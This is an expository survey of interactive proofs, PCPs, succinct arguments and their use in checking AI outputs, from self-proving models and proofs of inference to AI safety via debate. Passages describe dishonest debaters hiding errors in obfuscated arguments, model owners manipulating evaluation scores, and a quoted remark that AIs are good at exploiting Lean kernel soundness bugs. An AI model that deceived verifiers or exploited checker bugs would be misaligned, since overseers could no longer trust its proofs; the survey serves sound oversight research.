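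The prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked a = 0 in the first round, because 3a + 1 and 2a + 1 would both have been 1 and the prover could have told the truth from then on. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d values, so each round gives a lying prover a chance of at most d/|F| of escaping this way, where |F| is the number of values the verifier can pick from. Over v variables the chance is at most vd/|F|. Here that is 3 × 2/13, or nearly a half, so a real verifier would use a much larger prime.

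The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high, as *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) points out. Otherwise the prover could send a degree-12 polynomial that equals 2a + 1 everywhere except at a = 0, where it is 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and the verifier would miss the lie unless it happened to pick 0.

For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the degrees in each variable add up to at most 1,200, one for each literal. With a 128-bit prime, a false count passes with probability less than 1 in 10³⁵. The prover sends at most 1,300 numbers, or about 21 kilobytes, and the verifier needs only a few thousand arithmetic operations.

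The prover, by contrast, needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to follow the protocol directly, with further factors for the formula's length (Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Sum-check would not have helped with the 200-terabyte proof about red and blue numbers, because the formula there has up to 7,825 variables and no prover could add up 2^7,825 terms, even though checking would have been easy.

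### IP = PSPACE

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues used this technique in *Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems* (1992) to show that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir soon extended the result to all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

A typical PSPACE problem is whether a player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The formula for this is "there is a move a such that for every reply b there is a move c", and so on. In the polynomial, "for every b" becomes a product of the values at b = 0 and b = 1 instead of a sum. Each product can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after 100 of them the polynomials would be far too long to send. Alexander Shen's version of the proof avoids this by replacing powers such as c² with c as it goes, which doesn't change the polynomial's values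 when the variables are 0 or 1. The verifier uses extra rounds to check that the prover has made each replacement correctly.

Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can solve any problem that has an interactive proof. It goes through all possible conversations one at a time and computes the best chance that any prover has of making the verifier accept. So the class of problems with interactive proofs, called IP, equals PSPACE.

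This argument also limits how much power the honest prover needs. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) notes that polynomial memory is always enough, but the prover may need exponential time. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, Shamir's prover takes time 2^(S·log S) or more, according to MIT. This can be exponential in T, so proving the answer can take far longer than computing it.

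It is still a conjecture that questioning one prover lets a verifier check more than NP, because nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from NP, or even from P. The gain is proven for two provers who cannot communicate. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1990 that a verifier who questions them separately can check every problem in NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long certificates and is known to be larger than NP.

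Shamir's theorem also requires the computation to be written out in full, because the proof fails for some oracles. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports a new oracle for which a single prover cannot even convince a verifier of everything that quantum computers can solve quickly.

### Provers that run in polynomial time

Interactive proofs are of little use for outsourcing computations if the prover needs exponential time. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. Soundness still holds against provers of any power.

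Thaler's example is counting the triangles in a network of n dots, where a triangle is three dots that are all joined to one another. The prover and verifier describe each dot by a string of log n bits and turn the table of which dots are joined into a polynomial. A sum over 3 log n variables then counts each triangle six times, once for each order of its dots, so the number of triangles is one sixth of that sum. For 1,024 dots, sum-check takes 30 rounds and the prover sends at most 90 numbers. The verifier's main task is to evaluate the polynomial at one random point, which takes a few passes over a table of about a million entries, whereas testing every set of three dots would mean going through about 180 million sets. The prover can do its part in about n³ steps, roughly as many as it would need just to count the triangles.

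The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum handles any computation that a suitably regular circuit can perform in few layers. The prover runs the circuit and announces the output. Each gate's value depends on gates in the layer below, so a claim about one layer can be written as a sum over the next. The sum-check protocol reduces this to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the lower layer. Repeating this step for each layer leaves a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly. For a circuit with S gates and D layers, the verifier's time is proportional to the input length plus D times a power of log S.

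Many processors working in parallel could quickly evaluate a circuit with few layers, but some computations seem to need a long chain of steps. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum showed that a weak checker can also verify a large group of polynomial-time computations by asking questions, provided they use less than about √n memory.

Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, observes that any problem with a doubly-efficient interactive proof has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, since one computer can run both the prover and the verifier. It also has an algorithm that uses nearly linear memory. An NP-complete problem therefore cannot have such a proof unless it can be solved in randomised polynomial time. The verifier saves at most a polynomial amount of work, though that can still mean taking n² steps instead of n³.

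### Proofs that can be spot-checked

A verifier that reads only a few random lines of an ordinary proof can easily miss an error. If an assignment breaks one clause out of a million, a verifier that tests ten random clauses will almost certainly miss it. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several others proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which shows that a different proof format solves this problem.

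By the PCP theorem, anyone who has a certificate for an NP claim can efficiently rewrite it as a longer proof, of polynomial length, that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. The verifier reads the claim itself and tosses O(log n) coins, where n is the length of the claim, to choose which bits of the proof to read. It always accepts a correct proof of a true claim. If the claim is false, it rejects any supposed proof with probability at least 1/2.

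The new format has to spread any error over much of the proof. One way uses the hard-core bits of Goldreich and Levin. Given an assignment x, the prover makes a table of these bits with one entry for every string r of the same length, so the table for x = 1011 has 16 entries. The entry for r is 1 when x has an odd number of 1s in the places where r has a 1. The tables of two different assignments differ in exactly half their entries, even if the assignments differ in only one bit.

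Suppose the claim is that x satisfies these equations, in which only odd and even matter:

- x₁ + x₂ = 1
- x₂ + x₃ = 1
- x₃ + x₄ = 0

The verifier picks a random subset of the equations, say the first and the third, and adds them to get x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1. The table entry for r = 1111 gives the left-hand side, which is 1 because x = 1011 has three 1s, so the equation holds. If x broke even one equation out of a million, the sum of a random subset would be wrong half the time.

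The prover might have written a table that does not come from any assignment. To test for this, the verifier picks two random strings r and s and forms a third string that has a 1 wherever exactly one of them does. In a genuine table, the entries for r and s add up to the entry for the third string. If a table differs from every genuine one in at least a fraction δ of its entries, it fails this test with probability at least δ. To guard against a few remaining wrong entries, the verifier can compute each entry it needs as the sum of two others at random positions.

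Equations like these are easy to solve without help. For 3-SAT, the verifier also needs products of variables, which the prover can put in a second table. But the tables are exponentially long, and most of the work in proving the PCP theorem goes into shortening them, using polynomials like those in sum-check.

*The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* explains that in the theorem's strong form, the verifier reads only three bits of the proof. The theorem has consequences for approximation because log n coin flips have only polynomially many outcomes, so we can write down the verifier's test for each outcome as a small constraint on the bits of the proof. If the claim is true, all the constraints can hold at once, and if it is false, at most a fixed fraction can. Even a rough estimate of how many can hold would therefore settle the claim. In 1997, Johan Håstad used this approach to show that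 it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those where barely more than 7/8 of the clauses can hold at once. A random assignment already satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

### Succinct arguments

The PCP theorem reduces how much of the proof the verifier reads, but the prover still has to send all of it. A prover that sent only the requested bits could make them up to suit the questions. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this problem with a collision-resistant hash function. Such a function quickly shortens any string to, say, 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output.

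1. The prover divides the rewritten proof into blocks and hashes them in pairs. It then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. It sends the root.
2. The verifier picks the positions it wants to read.
3. The prover sends those blocks, together with the hashes that connect each of them to the root, and the verifier recomputes the connections.

For a proof with about a trillion blocks, each block comes with 40 hashes, which total about 1.3 kilobytes. To change a block after sending the root, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

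Such inputs must exist, because there are more long strings than 256-bit outputs. Convincing "proofs" of false claims therefore exist too, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them. Theorists call a protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power an argument, to distinguish it from a proof. Accepting this weaker soundness allows the protocol to be shorter. ZKProof (2020) notes strong evidence that interactive proofs for NP claims cannot be much shorter than the original certificates, whereas arguments can.

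Arguments always depend on an unproved assumption. Goldreich proves that if some protocol is sound against all efficient provers but not against unlimited ones, then PSPACE contains problems that no efficient randomised algorithm can solve. Nobody has proved that such problems exist. Anyone who learned to find collisions in the hash function could forge arguments from then on. But an argument that a verifier accepted before then would still be good evidence, whereas an old encrypted message loses its secrecy once its encryption is broken.

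Micali showed how to remove the interaction. The prover hashes the root and uses the result in place of the verifier's coin tosses, so the argument becomes a single string that anyone can check later. But if a false claim has a one in a million chance of passing, a dishonest prover can privately try about a million different roots and publish one that works. The chance of error must therefore be so small that no feasible number of attempts would succeed.

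According to Thaler, a naive implementation of the early theory would have needed trillions of years to produce a proof even for very short computations. The work required has fallen enormously since about 2010, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes succinct arguments as already widely used. Thaler mentions public blockchains as one application. Producing an argument still usually takes much more work than running the computation.

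### Programs that help check themselves

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied these ideas to ordinary software in 1989. Suppose a program P is meant to compute some function, and we want to know whether its answer on one input x is right. A program checker may run P on other inputs of its choice, and has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts, except with small probability.
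- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker reports a bug, except with small probability.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Not counting the time P takes, the checker must also be faster than any known way to compute the function. This prevents it from containing a second program for the same task, which might have the same bugs. A checker guarantees less than formal verification, which covers every input, but it does not need to examine P's code.

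Freivalds's test checks a matrix product without further calls to the program P, but the checker for graph isomorphism needs them. If P answers that two networks are isomorphic, the checker uses further calls to match their dots one at a time, then tests the matching. If P answers that they differ, the checker repeats the shuffling protocol with P as the prover. It picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles it, and runs P on the result and the first network. If the networks do differ, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker shuffled the first one. But if P was wrong and they are isomorphic, its answer cannot depend on which one the checker picked, so each round exposes the bug half the time.

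The same approach works for any decision problem in which both yes and no answers have interactive proofs, as long as the honest prover only needs to be able to solve that problem. P can then stand in for the prover, and soundness guarantees that a wrong answer is unlikely to be accepted, whatever bug P has. The hardest problems in PSPACE have checkers for this reason. Counting the solutions of a formula also has a checker, because a correct counting program can supply every message the prover sends in the sum-check protocol.

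Known methods can check a program P for 3-SAT only when it answers that a formula is satisfiable. The checker then uses P to build an assignment and tests it. When P answers that the formula is unsatisfiable, the checker needs an interactive proof whose honest prover can do no more than solve 3-SAT. The sum-check prover has to count solutions, which seems to be much harder, and no known protocol works with a weaker prover.

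## What can be checked about a learned system

Blum and Kannan's program checkers work just as well when the program is a neural network whose workings nobody understands. But there are several different things one might want to check. Suppose someone asks a trained model for the greatest common divisor of 221 and 119, the largest number that divides both, and the model answers 17. Here are four claims about it:

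- The answer 17 is correct.
- The answer came from the model that the provider advertises.
- The model is right for at least 99% of pairs, drawn from some stated distribution.
- The model is right for every pair.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, if the advertised model always answers 17, the first two claims are true here and the other two are false.

### Machine-checked proofs

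When a formal rule defines correctness, a verifier can judge an output without knowing anything about the model that produced it. A formal proof in Lean, for example, is a certificate that a program called a kernel can check. Writing formal proofs used to be very laborious. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

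On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone will read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct because the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the files compile, the theorem they prove is exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the proof.

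The last of these checks was surprisingly quick. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker processed the 62-gigabyte exported proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with only 76,000 lines, which passed all the checks that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran, including tests by six kernels (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

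None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. People also came to understand the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture only after it had been checked. OpenAI released that proof with its Lean certificate in early October, but Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs in the release seemed to have been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz first thought the write-up "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". By the end of the month, after working through it with several colleagues and an AI model, she was giving lectures on it.

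### What is left for people to check

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A more dangerous mistake is to write a statement that is trivially true. If this one also required a, b and c to be less than 0, no natural numbers would qualify, and every kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

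The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because its formal statement takes one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Other statements need many new definitions. At the time of Xena's post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, using about 5,600 lines for the crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the theorem had a proof, since a wrong definition could easily have made the theorem false.

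Readers also have to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. Xena counted 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

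The kernel can be wrong too. Openwall (2026) describes a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that appeared online on 25 July. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 takes every positive integer to 1.) Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. A bug in Lean's kernel let malicious code get any statement accepted. Lean (2026) released a fix on 28 July. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one that an attacker could exploit at the same time. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expected more such incidents because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

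Using many checkers makes this kind of attack harder, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers that the Lean community used for the Riemann hypothesis come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The community ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so the original files could not interfere.

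### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to any task that has an interactive proof. A person designs a verifier V for the task and proves that V's chance of accepting a wrong answer is always at most some small number s. The model gives an answer and then replies to V's questions. The model is β-self-proving if V accepts with probability at least β on inputs from a stated distribution. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s on the same distribution.

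The limit s applies to every input and every model, including one that is trying to deceive V, while β only measures how often, on average, this model convinces V. A user whose question is unusual, or who distrusts the model entirely, can therefore still rely on an answer that V accepts. If V rejects, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right but the model failed to prove it.

For greatest common divisors, the proof can be a pair of integers. For 221 and 119, the model could supply −1 and 2, since −1 × 221 + 2 × 119 = 17. V checks this sum and confirms that 17 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 221 and 119 also divides the sum, so none can be larger than 17. The same reasoning applies to other inputs, so V never accepts a wrong answer.

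Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such models:

- Transcript Learning uses records of conversations in which V accepted. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce the prover's side of them.
- In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that V accepts. The model must already succeed sometimes, or it has nothing to learn from.

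An efficient honest prover can generate the records for Transcript Learning. One can also start with a proof and construct a question to fit it, as when someone multiplies two primes to make a factoring problem, but this helps only if the resulting questions resemble those the model will face. Amit and colleagues also proved that Transcript Learning produces a (1 − ε)-self-proving model from a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², so halving the failure rate takes four times as many. The theorem assumes that the function being maximised is concave, which is not generally true for real neural networks.

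A model can be right nearly all the time and still fail to prove many of its answers. Amit and colleagues showed this by training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of pairs of numbers up to 10,000. When trained on answers alone, it was right more than 99% of the time but proved none of its answers. After Transcript Learning, it proved its answer about 60% of the time, and this rose to about 96% when the training records also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm.

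Developers now widely use a form of verifier feedback to train language models. Often the "verifier" just compares the model's answer with a known correct one, which works during training but gives users no way to check answers to new questions.

### Proofs that a particular model ran

A provider could charge for a large model and answer with a cheaper one. A proof of inference guards against this. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines it as a certificate that y is the output of a given model on input x, and distinguishes it from a proof that y is correct. A related certificate, a proof of learning, shows that a model was trained on certain data with certain settings.

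Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices, so the tools of interactive proofs apply directly. A typical method has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, much like the root hash in Kilian's protocol.
2. It runs the model on the customer's input, using whole-number arithmetic so that rounding is the same on every machine.
3. The sum-check protocol reduces claims about each layer's matrix products to claims about the layer before. Other techniques handle operations that are not simple arithmetic.
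4. The customer checks the remaining claims against the input and the commitment.

The provider can also hide the weights by making the proof zero-knowledge, so that it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) traces such proof systems from image-recognition networks to large language models.

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. In 2021 Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang needed 88 seconds to prove one run of an image classifier with 15 million weights, and the verifier needed about 0.06 seconds. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Without a proof, a fast graphics processor can do such a run in about a second. Long answers increase this overhead because a language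 model writes one word or word fragment at a time. Proof systems have been getting faster, so these figures may now be too high.

A proof of inference does not show that the answer is correct, that the model is accurate or that its weights are free of hidden flaws. The proof would be equally valid for a model that always answered 17. Even a proof that a model scored 95% on a test is weak evidence of its accuracy if the owner chose the test. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, note that owners can manipulate such scores by choosing the training data, test data and scoring method.

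### Accuracy on a distribution

The direct way to measure how often a model is right is to test it on random inputs. Estimating its error rate to within g takes on the order of 1/g² tests, or about 10,000 for a precision of one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. If each test needs an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment, this may be too expensive for an outside auditor.

Couteau and colleagues have the model's owner run most of the evaluations. In the simplest version, the auditor picks 10,000 random inputs, and the owner runs the model on all of them and reports each result. The auditor then repeats a few hundred of these evaluations, chosen at random. To lower the reported error rate by one percentage point, the owner would have to misreport 100 of the 10,000 results. Checking 100 results at random exposes this about 63% of the time, and checking 300 exposes it about 95%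 of the time. To detect an error of size g in the reported rate, the auditor needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g, while the owner needs a number proportional to 1/g². The study proves that no protocol can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

The savings apply only to evaluations. If the inputs come from a real population, such as patients or chatbot users, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² fresh ones, and questioning the owner does not reduce this number. If a public program generates the inputs from random seeds, the auditor needs only about 1/g inputs. The seeds can come from a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model. The owner then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can spot-check the results. But synthetic inputs may not resemble real ones, and the protocol does not test whether they do. It also assumes that the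 owner does not change the model after learning which inputs the audit will use.

The same method can certify any rate defined by a yes-or-no rule, including the share of harmful outputs or the difference in error rates between two groups of people. The owner and the auditor may apply the rule differently, especially when people do the scoring. If they can disagree on 1% of cases, a gap of 5 percentage points counts as only 3, because the method subtracts twice the disagreement rate. The owner then needs about 1,100 evaluations instead of 400, again ignoring constants. The guarantee disappears if the disagreement rate is at least half the gap.

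A 3% error rate may be excellent for one task and poor for another. Probably approximately correct (PAC) verification, which Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced in 2021, therefore tests whether a model is close to the best in a given class. The verifier chooses the class, an error margin ε and a failure probability δ. If the prover is honest, the verifier obtains a model whose error rate is at most ε above the lowest in the class, except with probability δ. A dishonest prover can make the verifier accept a worse model with probability at most δ.

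The claim that a model is nearly the best in its class resembles the optimality claims of earlier sections, since it concerns every model in the class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a general protocol for checking it. The verifier collects labelled examples, meaning inputs with their correct outputs, and sends them to the prover. The prover returns a model that supposedly fits them almost as well as any in the class can. If the models are short to describe and quick to run, an interactive proof can check this. The number of examples grows as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures how flexible the class is, ε is the allowed gap from the best model, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Learning needs about as many examples, so the protocol reduces the verifier's computation but not the data it needs.

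Goldwasser and colleagues found a class for which the verifier needs only about √d examples, while learning needs about d. For another class, the prover has to request labels for inputs of its choice, but the verifier needs only random examples. The verifier mixes inputs whose labels it already knows into its questions to the prover, which cannot tell which ones these are. But they also found a class for which verifying takes nearly as many examples as learning.

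A second prover can save much more work. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing a single prediction may mean making the proteins and imaging them under an electron microscope. The researcher sends the same random inputs to two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest, and asks each for the models' predictions and the true results. If the provers agree on everything, all the reports are right. If they disagree about a result, the researcher runs that one experiment and then trusts only the prover who was right.

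Random inputs rarely distinguish two very accurate models. If one model errs on one input in a billion and the other on two, the researcher would need around a billion random inputs to see any difference. Canetti and colleagues therefore designed a protocol in which the provers help the researcher sample at random from only the inputs on which the models disagree, with checks that the sample is fair. If every input is equally likely, about 1/ε² of these inputs are enough to pick a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. The researcher still needs only one experiment. With a single prover, comparable precision would require knowing the true answer for almost every possible input.

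The heavy computation falls to the provers, who may need exponential time even if they can inspect both models completely. To see why, one can build model A to err on exactly one input, and model B to err on two inputs for every satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula. A then has at most half B's error rate if the formula is satisfiable, and B makes no errors if it isn't. A protocol that reliably picks the better model would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

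### Behaviour on every input

A model that fails on one input in a billion will pass almost any audit based on random samples, but an adversary who finds that input can use it repeatedly. Neural network verification aims to rule out such failures by analysing the weights. It determines whether any input in a specified range makes the network produce an output defined as bad.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that finding a bad input for such networks is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units.

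The formula with variables a, b, c and d shows why. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, and let the network's output be the sum of the following terms:

- For each clause, add ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals), where ¬a counts as 1 − a. For clause 6, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c, this is ReLU(a + b + c − 2).
- For each variable, add a term like a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

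No term is negative. If all four inputs are 1, clause 6 contributes 1 and the other terms are 0, so the output is 1. If a and b are 0 and c and d are 1, the output is 0. The network can output 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. With the eighth clause added, the output is always positive, but proving this amounts to proving the formula unsatisfiable.

A bad input is a short certificate that a network is unsafe. If the input has too many digits to write down, the certificate can instead list which ReLU units are active. With those fixed, the network behaves like a linear function, so linear programming can find a bad input. But if NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short certificate of safety in any proof system.

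In practice, verification tools calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's output. If the bounds show that a unit is always active or always inactive, the tool can treat it as linear. Otherwise it may split the problem into two cases, much as travelling salesman solvers branch on whether the tour uses a link. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLU units each. Trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units would have been infeasible, but the tool proved several safety properties.

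Later tools can handle much larger networks on some questions. In 2022, VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools, added an image classifier with 138 million weights. The claims to check covered changes to the input ranging from a single altered pixel to slight changes in all 150,528 values. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, because even a large network has few undecided units when the range of inputs is small. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights as that classifier.

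"Every input" in these tests usually means every input close to a particular example. A proof that no slight change to one photograph of a stop sign can fool a classifier does not cover a different photograph. A proof covering all photographs of stop signs would require a formula that defines which images show a stop sign, and nobody knows how to write one.

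## Checking when correctness rests on human judgement

For many tasks, nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as correct. Whether a contract protects the client or a medical study has a serious flaw depends on what a competent person would decide after looking at it. Theorists can still analyse how to check such work if they treat that person as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect.

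### Judgement as an oracle

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is good if a lawyer would find every one acceptable. An otherwise ordinary computer program could ask the lawyer about each clause and combine the answers. The claim that the contract is good is then a claim about the program's output, which a verifier would like to check without asking all 10,000 questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgements like the lawyer's as answers from an oracle, and uses the oracle to represent search results and sensor readings too.

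The model makes the strong assumption that the judge is an oracle whose answers define what is correct, so the lawyer is never wrong about a clause. The only difficulty in the model is that there are too many clauses to ask the lawyer about.

### Proof systems that relativise

A theorem about proof systems relativises if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation being checked can all query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Relativising is a weakness in an argument meant to prove P ≠ NP, but it is a requirement when correctness rests on human judgement, because nobody can supply that judgement as source code and it has to be treated as an oracle. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, which holds that to matter for AI safety "an interactive proof result must relativize".

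IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Its proof uses the sum-check protocol, in which the verifier evaluates a formula's polynomial at values like a = 5, which stand for neither true nor false. A lawyer could not supply such an evaluation, because a lawyer can only judge actual clauses and no clause corresponds to a = 5.

A cleverer protocol would not help. Suppose the lawyer finds all 10,000 clauses acceptable, and an honest prover convinces a verifier of this after the verifier asks the lawyer 100 questions. Now suppose the lawyer instead objects to one clause, chosen at random. A dishonest prover can send the messages an honest prover would send if there were no objection. The verifier will notice only if it asks the lawyer about that clause, and the probability of that is about 1%.

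*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for an oracle that gives random answers. For any time limit t, some computation with t steps has no single-prover protocol in which the verifier's number of queries grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited access to the oracle.

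### Debate

A second prover who knows which clause is bad can name it, so the lawyer has to read only that clause. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) develops this into a general method in which two provers argue for opposite answers before a judge.

Suppose one debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The debater must say how many of the 26 are in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of the debater's counts is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about seven rounds, the dispute is about a single number, such as whether 100 is prime, and the judge can settle it. For the numbers up to 2ⁿ, about n rounds are enough.

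The argument relativises, because it does not depend on what a prime is and works just as well if the final question is whether a lawyer accepts a particular clause. The same holds for every problem in PSPACE. For example, if the question is whether a player can force a win in a game, two debaters can play it out, and the judge only has to look at the final position. The 2018 theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer.

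The judge has to be right about the one question on which the debate ends. The theorem also assumes optimal play, which may require exponential time. In the example, the opponent has to count primes to find the false half. The best method that *AI safety via debate* cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes up to 2ⁿ.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If a computation takes T steps, one debater writes out a record of all of them, the other names a step it believes is wrong, and the verifier checks that step. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T time. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, regardless of T. The verifier can also question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate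 their answers.

The method also works when a debater proposes its own solution, as long as a person with enough time could check the full argument for it. Both debaters must be able to predict the judge's answers accurately, since they work through the whole computation without asking a person.

People do not always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered an oracle whose answers are random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study, estimating that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this estimate, the verifier asks a sample of raters, and the model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

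This version needs on the order of K² human answers, where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in the judge's probabilities. If the result depends on the lawyer's answer about one randomly chosen clause, K = 1. If a contract passes only when the lawyer accepts all 10,000 clauses, K is about 10,000, because lowering the chance of accepting each clause from 100% to 99.99% lowers the chance that the contract passes to 37%. K² is then far larger than the number of clauses, so the debate saves the lawyer no work. Even when K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers with the constants in the published protocol, although a version of the theorem checked in Lean uses different constants.

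### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out the full record may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system might reach its answer by a short computation, even though a version that humans could check would be far too long to produce. The debaters could instead split the claim into smaller claims and pursue only one at each stage, as with the primes. But a debater with limited computing power may not know which of the smaller claims is false.

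Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 400-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 200-digit primes. The debater, who doesn't need to know these primes, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent can run a fast primality test and be sure that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which one would require information about the factors that nobody knows how to get quickly.

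BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a recording of a 2020 post by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. The researchers had no fix. A judge could reject any argument too complicated to search for errors, but many honest arguments would then fail too.

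### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the second debater's job so that it no longer has to find the error. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The other debater, called the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further.
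4. When the subclaims are simple enough, a human judges the last one.

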